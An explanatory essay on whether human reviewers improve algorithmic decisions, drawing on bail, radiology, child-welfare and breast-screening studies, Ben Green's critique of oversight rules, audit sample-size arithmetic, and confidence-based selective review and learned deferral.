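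*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) got round part of the problem by using differences between judges. It studied bail decisions in New York City, where the assignment of cases to judges was close to random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 miss court. An algorithm could then pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 for hypothetical detention. Because all 900 were released, the records show whether each of those 100 missed court. If 60 did, the remaining 800 include 120 who missed court, compared with the strict judge's 140. Adding the algorithm's 100 detentions to the lenient judge's 100 would therefore match the strict judge's 200, with 20 fewer people missing court.

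This method can test the effect of detaining more people than the lenient judges did, but not of releasing anyone they detained. The study's best-known results came from a simulation in which an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. To run the simulation, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. They also compared judges with an algorithm that would replace them, not one whose decisions judges could correct. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) later developed ways to measure whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm's recommendations.

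### An experiment that compares all three

Random assignment can replace some of these assumptions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that is used to recommend one or the other. The judge received the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Defendants didn't know whether the judge had it, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

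The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge required no deposit from someone who then got into trouble, or set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They could observe the mistaken releases but not the needless bail. However, because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people either received one, which the records show, or faced needless cash bail. So any increase in correct releases must be matched by an equal fall in needless bail:

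change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases)

Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, the judge releases 560 people who behave well and 190 who don't. In 1,000 cases with the score, the figures are 565 and 175. The score has prevented 15 mistaken releases and five needless bail decisions, or 20 errors, even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

Measuring the score alone is harder because the court never let it decide. But the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. In the group where the judge did not see the score, the decisions compare as follows:

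| Score's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | The outcome, which is the same for both |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | Whether the judge or the score was right |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | Nothing about who was right |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Nothing, but both are right or both are wrong |

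Only the 89 cases leave the comparison uncertain. The score was right and the judge wrong in all 89 if every one of those defendants would have behaved well on a signature bond, and the reverse is true if none would have. The difference between the two error rates could therefore vary by 178 cases out of 943, or about 19 percentage points. The researchers narrowed this range by also using the other half of the trial, where the judge and the score disagreed less often.

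Showing the judge the score increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but made no statistically significant difference to the overall error rate or to either kind of mistake. Following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. For new violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The researchers then gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model that newer systems have long overtaken, and it was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

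Whether the judge did better than the score overall depends on the weight given to needless bail. With new crime of any kind as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was better only if needless bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a mistaken release. For violent crime, a ratio of 0.35 was enough. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Results were similar when the score was compared with a judge who had seen it. That comparison matters most for a rule requiring a human, and in this court it favours keeping the judge. But the data were interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and a judge who attends the hearing has far more information than the score's nine inputs provide.

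*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a Utah trial of the same score, in which judges were, by contrast, harsher than the score. When judges did not have the score, 52.7% of their decisions imposed cash bail on someone the score would have released. With so many unknown outcomes, the range calculated from the Dane County table would span more than 100 percentage points before any narrowing. The researchers therefore made a stronger assumption, that among defendants with similar files, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the defendants would behave. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files.

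The extra assumption also let Imai and colleagues refine what counts as a mistake. The Dane County method treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond. But bail might prevent one person's offence, make no difference to another's, and cause a third person to offend. They weight these possibilities separately. In their results, judges given the score generally looked better the more heavily cash bail was counted against a decision, since they imposed it less often.

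### Quality beyond the average

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 benefit decisions, an error rate of 2%. The first underpays 190 people by £10 a month and wrongly refuses ten people a monthly payment of £400, which costs claimants £5,900 a month in total. The second makes 100 mistakes of each kind, which costs claimants £41,000 a month.

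Analysts of financial risk often average the losses in the worst cases. For the worst 1% of decisions here, that average is £49 under one system and £400 under the other. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that when some outcomes are missing, this average too can only be given as a range. Lonkar proposes a simpler safeguard for financial software: a separate limit on critical errors that applies however good the average is elsewhere. An agency could set the same kind of limit on wrongful refusals.

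An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. The same 200 mistakes could be 90 among 9,000 citizens (1%) and 110 among 1,000 recent migrants (11%). In Dane County, the score's excess of needless bail was particularly large for non-white arrestees. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes comparing groups only among people the system accepted as naive, and considers using a model to predict the missing answers. That model may also make errors. The reference standard can be unfair too. The Utah researchers recorded a new offence when police arrested or cited someone. If police watch one group more closely, its members will appear riskier than other people who behave the same way, and harsh decisions about them will appear more accurate.

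Reviewers should also be consistent with one another, so that a claimant's income doesn't depend on who handles the file. Raw agreement rates exaggerate consistency because some agreement happens by chance. Two caseworkers who each refuse 10% of claims at random will agree on about 82% of them. At that refusal rate, 90% agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since software that wrongly refuses everyone with a borrowed R700 is perfectly consistent.

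If the software estimates the probability that a claimant lacks entitlement, auditors can check its calibration, meaning whether those probabilities match how often claimants turn out to lack it. About 70% of claimants who score 0.7 should lack entitlement. Reviewers who see the scores need them to be calibrated to know which claims deserve more attention. But software can be calibrated and still not distinguish one claimant from another, as when 10% of all claimants lack entitlement and it gives everyone a score of 0.1. Checking the high scores also means investigating refused claims, which agencies have less reason to revisit.

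Finally, a correct decision can rest on a bad reason. Suppose software refuses a man because it mistakes a loan for income, but he also has undeclared wages that disqualify him. An audit of results would count the refusal as correct, yet the software will make the same mistake with the next eligible applicant who has a loan. Lonkar recommends that software link each figure to its place in the document so that a reviewer can check it. Reviewers' reasons need checking too. Benk and Miller had participants in their word puzzles identify the words that supported their answer. An agency could ask caseworkers to mark the evidence for each decision, then have auditors judge that evidence separately from the result.

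### How many cases an audit needs

Even with a perfect reference standard, a small audit can't measure a low error rate precisely. If auditors investigate 500 random decisions and find ten wrong, they estimate an error rate of 2%. The standard error, which measures how much such estimates vary by chance, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 0.8% to 3.2%, so an agency that had promised to keep errors below 3% couldn't yet say it had done so.

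Suppose the agency wants to compare two systems whose true error rates, p₁ and p₂, are 2% and 3%. A standard formula gives the number of cases it must audit for each:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Distinguishing 2% from 3% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases per system and 7,600 in total. At an hour per case, one auditor would need more than four years of full-time work. Distinguishing 2% from 2.5% would take nearly 14,000 cases per system, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

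Some questions need fewer cases, such as whether software with a 2% error rate meets a fixed limit of 3%, which takes about 2,000 cases to show. Running both systems on the same claims also helps, because auditors have to establish each correct answer only once. If the better system shares half of its errors with the worse one, about 2,350 claims are enough. To learn only whether reviewers correct more decisions than they make wrong, an agency can audit just the decisions they changed, since review doesn't affect the accuracy of the rest. To estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, auditors must also sample the unchanged decisions, which contain the errors reviewers missed.

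Other complications raise the number of cases needed. If a group makes up a tenth of claimants, a random sample of 3,800 contains only about 380 of its members, too few to tell a 2% error rate from a 3% one within that group. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but Lonkar notes that invoices from one supplier may not be. Similarly, if one employer's late tax return causes ten wrongful refusals, they are closer to one mistake than to ten. If a sample contains 20 claims from each employer and the errors within an employer have a correlation of just 0.05, the auditors need almost twice as many cases.

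An audit that finds no errors can also mislead. If auditors check 100 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Software that gets 2% of decisions wrong would pass such an audit about 13% of the time. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, auditors would need to check about 300 without finding an error.

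## What studies find when a human is added to the machine

Hundreds of experiments compare people working with AI to people working alone. Far fewer also test the AI alone, which is the comparison an agency needs before it requires a reviewer. In those that do, when the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person made the results worse on average than the AI's own. Some reviewers do improve on the machine, and studies of judges, radiologists and child-welfare staff suggest some reasons.

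### The average across experiments

The largest synthesis is AutoAnalysis, in which Vaccaro and colleagues use AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results. The version of 26 October 2026 combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the experimenters also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

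Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. It allows researchers to combine studies that use different scales. Suppose caseworkers average 70 points on a test of their decisions, with a standard deviation of 10. With a g of 0.53, caseworkers using AI would average 75.3, better than about 70% of those working without it. If the AI alone scored 78.8, caseworkers using AI would fall 3.5 points short of it, a g of −0.35.

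*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This last result is probably the most relevant to a rule requiring review, because agencies tend to automate decisions when they think the software is better than their staff.

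One set of experiments described in the 2024 analysis shows both outcomes. An AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People got 55% of the hotel reviews right alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They must have overturned at least 5.5% of its correct answers. With the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. As the arithmetic of review shows, a weaker reviewer can still help by intervening only on strong evidence, but these averages suggest that few people do this.

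Results vary widely around the averages, and in the 2026 synthesis more than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its output, though the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. These comparisons are exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for testing many factors at once.

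The synthesis has several limits when applied to a benefits office. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so it excludes software like South Africa's grant checks. It combines measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality. The comparison with the AI alone comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The baseline is also slightly unfair to the pair, because it uses whichever party scored higher in each experiment, and some of those higher scores are due to luck. Most participants were not reviewers in the legal sense. They received advice and then made a decision, with no claimant to answer to and no deadline for clearing a stack of files.

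### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Field studies avoid some of these problems because the decisions are real. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

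A judge who prefers to release more people will usually see more missed court dates, even if they are as good as the algorithm at telling who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 16% of those released get into trouble. The researchers would compare that 16% with the rate if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This required estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Because cases reached the judges almost at random, the researchers could base the estimate on cases heard by lenient judges who released nearly everyone with a low score.

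By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but that figure is much less certain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 41% to 97%).

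These estimates depend on the extrapolation from lenient judges. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and still puts the share at 87% or more. The judges might also have been pursuing other aims, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The finding may not hold elsewhere. In the Dane County trial, the judge made fewer errors about new violent crime than the score alone would have.

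The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the bad ones, and at the same risk scores. To find out how the two groups differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm had. If the judges had followed these predictions, the two groups would have got almost identical results. The good judges' decisions were better than the predictions, and the bad judges' were worse. The difference therefore came mostly from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked, such as signs of mental illness or a detailed account of the charge.

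In a survey, the good judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances when deciding whether to impose money bail, while the bad judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After police arrested another released defendant for a serious violent crime, the bad judges started detaining more low-risk people, which did not reduce misconduct.

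Years of experience, a law degree and political party didn't predict which judges would do well. Police work was the only background that did, and judges who had done it were less likely to be in the better group. Past results were more useful. The correlation between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise. A court could therefore learn something about who should have the power to override, but only if it recorded judges' results.

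Greater public scrutiny didn't help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct barely changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves from blame rather than checking the algorithm more carefully.

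### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Bail judges get little feedback, and the hearings in that city usually lasted less than five minutes. Radiologists are specialists who read images all day, so they might make better use of a machine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They read the X-rays in four conditions: with no other information, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had no access to the histories. The study measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

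The AI, an algorithm first described in 2019, agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions closed about 18% of the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's, but didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Having the clinical history did, reducing their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%. Paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to how they used the AI.

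The average of roughly zero conceals gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who had been confident, and right, that nothing was wrong. More information can't make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a simple model:

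log-odds after seeing the AI = own log-odds + b × evidence from the AI

An ideal reader would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know, and would give that evidence full weight. The radiologists in the study made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own although both had looked at the same X-ray.

Counting the same evidence twice can turn a sound judgement into a mistake, whereas merely giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its help. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 40%. If that estimate were independent, it would multiply the odds by six, and the radiologist should go up to 86%. Because it adds no new evidence, the radiologist should stay at 50%. A radiologist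 who counts the shadow twice but gives the AI half weight ends up at 71%.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, re-analysed the radiology data and also found that people gave the AI too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, so warning reviewers not to trust the machine may make some of them worse. The radiologists did have something to contribute, since a statistically ideal combination of their judgement and the AI's would have beaten 86% of them, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Because the radiologists couldn't achieve that combination, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

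The participants might do better with practice, since they had seen only fifty example cases before they started. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have begun checking less carefully, and the override rate can't show which. Patient mortality didn't change, but deaths are too rare and have too many other causes to reveal a modest change in accuracy. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's diagnosis may still depend on which radiologist reads the scan.

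### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that ordinary staff can catch a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. Staff decided whether to send someone to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough. For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores as if parts of a family's record were blank. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

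De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported the staff's decisions. The agency later offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. Even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a high-risk call as if the score had been correct.

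They were less successful with scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66% of the calls the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. If a correct mark always meant that an investigation was right, their catch rate would be 43% and their false override rate about a third. By the break-even formula, such reviewers would reduce errors only if roughly 40% or more of the marks were wrong. This calculation underrates the staff, because the score covers only one of the things they have to consider. For instance, a high-risk family may already have been investigated recently. Still, the study doesn't show that their overrides improved decisions overall.

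De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which still contained the missing information. Staff had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to read a file without it. People hired later may not have that experience. The score came with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the blank fields, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the original records. Because the study was retrospective and not a planned experiment, it can't establish which of these factors mattered.

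The fault also produced errors that staff were well placed to catch, because the software had lost information that they could see. South Africa's grant appeals offer no such advantage, because they repeat the software's own check. Staff may also have paid little attention to many of the scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but took notice of extreme ones. People who ignore a score avoid its errors but also get no benefit when it is right.

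The good reviewers all had useful information that the machine lacked, but having it wasn't enough. Good and bad judges worked from the same kind of report, and the radiologists who read a patient's history still misused the AI's prediction. A reviewer also has to know which extra facts matter and how much the machine's prediction adds to what they already know. It is therefore risky for an agency to assume that review will work because its files are good or its staff are senior.

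### Whether review reduces discrimination

Legislatures often hope that a human reviewer will prevent discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes, but reviewers didn't prevent discrimination in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either one. Participants who used the fair AI made choices with less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

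Reviewers can easily miss discrimination because it is often invisible in a single file. Suppose a bank's software requires foreign applicants to earn £3,000 a year more than citizens. A loan officer who opens a foreign applicant's file sees somebody whose income is a little too low. To notice the discrimination, the officer would need to see that the software had accepted citizens with the same income, which is hard to do when reviewing cases one at a time. An analyst with a spreadsheet of all the decisions would have a much better chance.

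Reviewers can also introduce discrimination. In experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, people predicted how defendants would behave, some with the help of a risk score. According to *Man and machine*, people who saw the score made more accurate predictions, but they still did significantly worse than the score alone. They also showed racial bias in how they used the score. Green and Chen later found that seeing a score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, without realizing it. These decisions were simulated, but something similar has happened in court.

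Kentucky gave its judges a risk score partly to encourage them to release more people without cash bail. Albright (2023) found that a lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame if a release went wrong. But lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants who had the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize two reasons from an earlier version of her work: judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

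There are also counterexamples. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk scores, recounts that Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and that they often didn't. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm would have, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. Allegheny County's screeners did not significantly widen or narrow the existing gaps. So there is no general reason to expect a reviewer to reduce discrimination, and an agency that relies on one for this should at least count overrides separately for each group.

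### Green's case against oversight rules

By 2021, discouraging evidence had led Green to argue that governments should stop relying on human reviewers to make algorithms safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 require that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that the documents seldom cite evidence that people can do what the rules require. Those that mention research usually do so to warn that people rely too much on machines.

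Green's first objection is that the rules don't work. An office can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Discretion doesn't solve the problem if people use it badly, and most of the studies Green cites found that they do. Green thinks the usual ingredients of meaningful review don't solve it either. Reviewers in many courts could already override the algorithm, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

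His second objection is that an ineffective rule can be worse than no rule, because it makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is self-defeating, because if the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough.

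A reviewer also gives managers somebody to blame. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software, the police chief said the software hadn't failed and the investigation had been sloppy. Yet he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen to give detectives that system.

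Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it in important decisions. The agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software was, and decisions that call for a lot of individual judgement would normally stay with people. If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would have to show by experiment that they could do the job, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use the system. It would then publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how people used the algorithm.

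If the agency can't show that review works, Green would generally have people decide without the algorithm rather than let the software decide alone. He accepts decisions made mainly by software only where the software is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion.

The newer studies support much of Green's first objection. On average, people still don't improve on a machine that is better than they are, and most of the bail judges made the algorithm's results worse. But the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. A tenth of the judges improved the results, Dane County's judge did well compared with the score, and Green cites Allegheny County as an exception. His second objection rests on cases like *Loomis* and Detroit, which show that officials use human oversight as a defence. They don't show how often an agency would have rejected a bad system if it couldn't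 have promised a reviewer, and none of the experiments described here measured that.

Green asks for evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that people can oversee it. In the 2026 synthesis, people with AI usually beat people alone, so the first requirement is now fairly easy to meet. An agency could meet that requirement even if reviewers made its system less accurate. The proposal works only if regulators enforce both requirements and insist on a comparison with the machine alone.

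### Bad design or an impossible task?

Defenders of review can reply that these studies tested bad arrangements. The bail judges mostly decided from a written report before hearing from the defendant, and the radiologists could not tell how much the AI's opinion overlapped with theirs. If most experiments show people the machine's answer and then ask them to choose, the poor results are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task. On average, those pairs did slightly better than either alone, although the result could easily be due to chance.

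The radiology experiment is the best support for this reply, because it shows that the radiologists had information that could have improved accuracy. They lost its benefit when they combined it with the AI's. An agency might avoid that loss by asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's, or by having the person and the machine decide separately and sending only their disagreements to a second person. Green agrees that better design could help and mentions the first idea.

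He doubts that it will help enough, for a reason that goes back to early research on automation. Agencies buy software because it does a job better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether an expert is wrong can be harder than answering the question oneself. This argument is strong when the reviewer and the machine have the same evidence, as with the fake hotel reviews, but much weaker when the reviewer can see something the machine can't. For example, a reviewer can read a letter that says the money was a loan without being better than the software at predicting fraud.

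So the failures justify putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a particular arrangement works, though they don't show that review is impossible. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on poor design, and no result could refute the claim that a better design would work. Meeting this burden would take less work than agencies might fear, because auditors in a trial on past claims need to investigate only the decisions that reviewers changed. If 60% of the changes were corrections, auditing about 200 of them would give an 80% chance of showing that more than half of all the changes were corrections. Half is the break-even point when all mistakes are equally harmful.

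If the reviewers fail, Green recommends dropping the software by default. But in many of these experiments people did worse without AI than with it, so an agency that followed his advice could make more mistakes than before. The agency should first test how well its staff decide the same claims without the software.

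## Choosing which decisions a human must see

An agency can use selective review, in which it sends some automated decisions to a person according to a stated rule and lets the rest take effect without review.

An agency can select decisions for review by the software's confidence, so that a caseworker sees any refusal that scored only just above the threshold. It can select by outcome, checking refusals but not awards, or by stakes, checking any decision that would stop a family's only income. It can also pick out unusual cases. For example, a fisherman who is paid once a year differs from the monthly earners in the software's data, so a confident score for him may be unreliable. Finally, the agency can review a random sample. This is an inefficient way to correct errors, but it lets the agency estimate how many errors the other methods miss.

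### When a case is worth reviewing

The earlier test for a batch of decisions, that review should remove more harm than it adds plus the cost of the work, also applies to a single case if p, the probability that this particular decision is wrong, takes the place of the batch's error rate. The agency should review the case if:

p × d × M > (1 − p) × f × N + R

Here d is still the catch rate, f the false override rate, M the harm from a missed error, N the harm from a needless override and R the cost of one review. Rearranging gives the threshold:

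p > (f × N + R) / (d × M + f × N)

The reviewer in the earlier examples catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions. If a missed error costs £500, wrongly changing a correct decision costs £50 and a review costs £3, the agency should review any decision with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. If a missed error cost £50 instead, the threshold would rise to 19%.

To apply this rule, the agency needs an estimate of p for each case. If the software's scores are calibrated, a refusal with a score of 0.75 has a 25% chance of being wrong and one with a score of 0.99 has a 1% chance. With a 2% threshold, a caseworker would check refusals that score below 0.98, and the agency would send out the rest without human review.

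Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions. It is unsure about 1,000 of them and gets 20% of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 1% wrong. The same reviewer would have these effects:

| Decisions reviewed | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| The 1,000 unsure ones | 80 | 16 | 226 |
| The 9,000 confident ones | 36 | 178 | 432 |
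| All 10,000 | 116 | 194 | 368 |

Reviewing only the low-confidence decisions removes more than a fifth of the errors for a tenth of the work, whereas reviewing every decision leaves more errors than reviewing none. Weighting mistakes by their cost doesn't change the conclusion in this case. If a missed error costs £500 and a needless override costs £50, reviewing the high-confidence decisions would prevent about £9,000 of harm but cost £27,000 in staff time.

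### A trial in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the largest test of this idea, a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

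Screening with the AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, or about 1.1 per woman instead of two.

The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks rather than from choosing where to use a second reader. The trial is good evidence for moving reviewers' time towards riskier cases. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it didn't test letting low-risk cases pass with no human reader.

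### Whether confidence picks out the errors

A confidence rule works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records. They found that two systems can make the same number of mistakes but differ greatly in how much their confidence drops when they are wrong. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence in it, and verdicts below a set confidence level would go to a clinician.

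The share of correct final answers is then:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of verdicts that the organization accepts without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. They required strong statistical evidence that at least 76% of final answers were right.

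Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Yet to meet the standard, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because, by the formula, about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. An agency that chooses software by error rate alone could therefore pay for a third more review than it needs.

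Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time instead of having clinicians review the cases, then calculated how far their accuracy could fall before each system failed. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 needed about 81%. The gap in review rates is also less exact than it looks, because some systems gave only a few distinct levels of confidence and their thresholds could move only in large steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician.

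### Learned deferral

A confidence rule is based on how likely the software is to be wrong, but not on whether a person would do better. Suppose the software is 70% sure of each of two refusals. In one, a caseworker could phone the claimant, ask about a deposit and get the answer right 90% of the time. The other depends on cash earnings that nobody can trace, and the caseworker would be right 60% of the time. A confidence rule treats the two cases alike, although only the first should go to the caseworker.

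In learned deferral, developers train a model to send a person the cases that the person is likely to decide better than the software. They train it on past cases for which they have the software's answer, a person's answer and the correct one, so that it learns which kinds of case each tends to get right. They can add a penalty for each handover so that the model doesn't pass on cases for a trivial gain. The method needs a record of people's decisions on a wide range of cases, including ones that the software would normally handle, and a reference standard for scoring both the people and the software.

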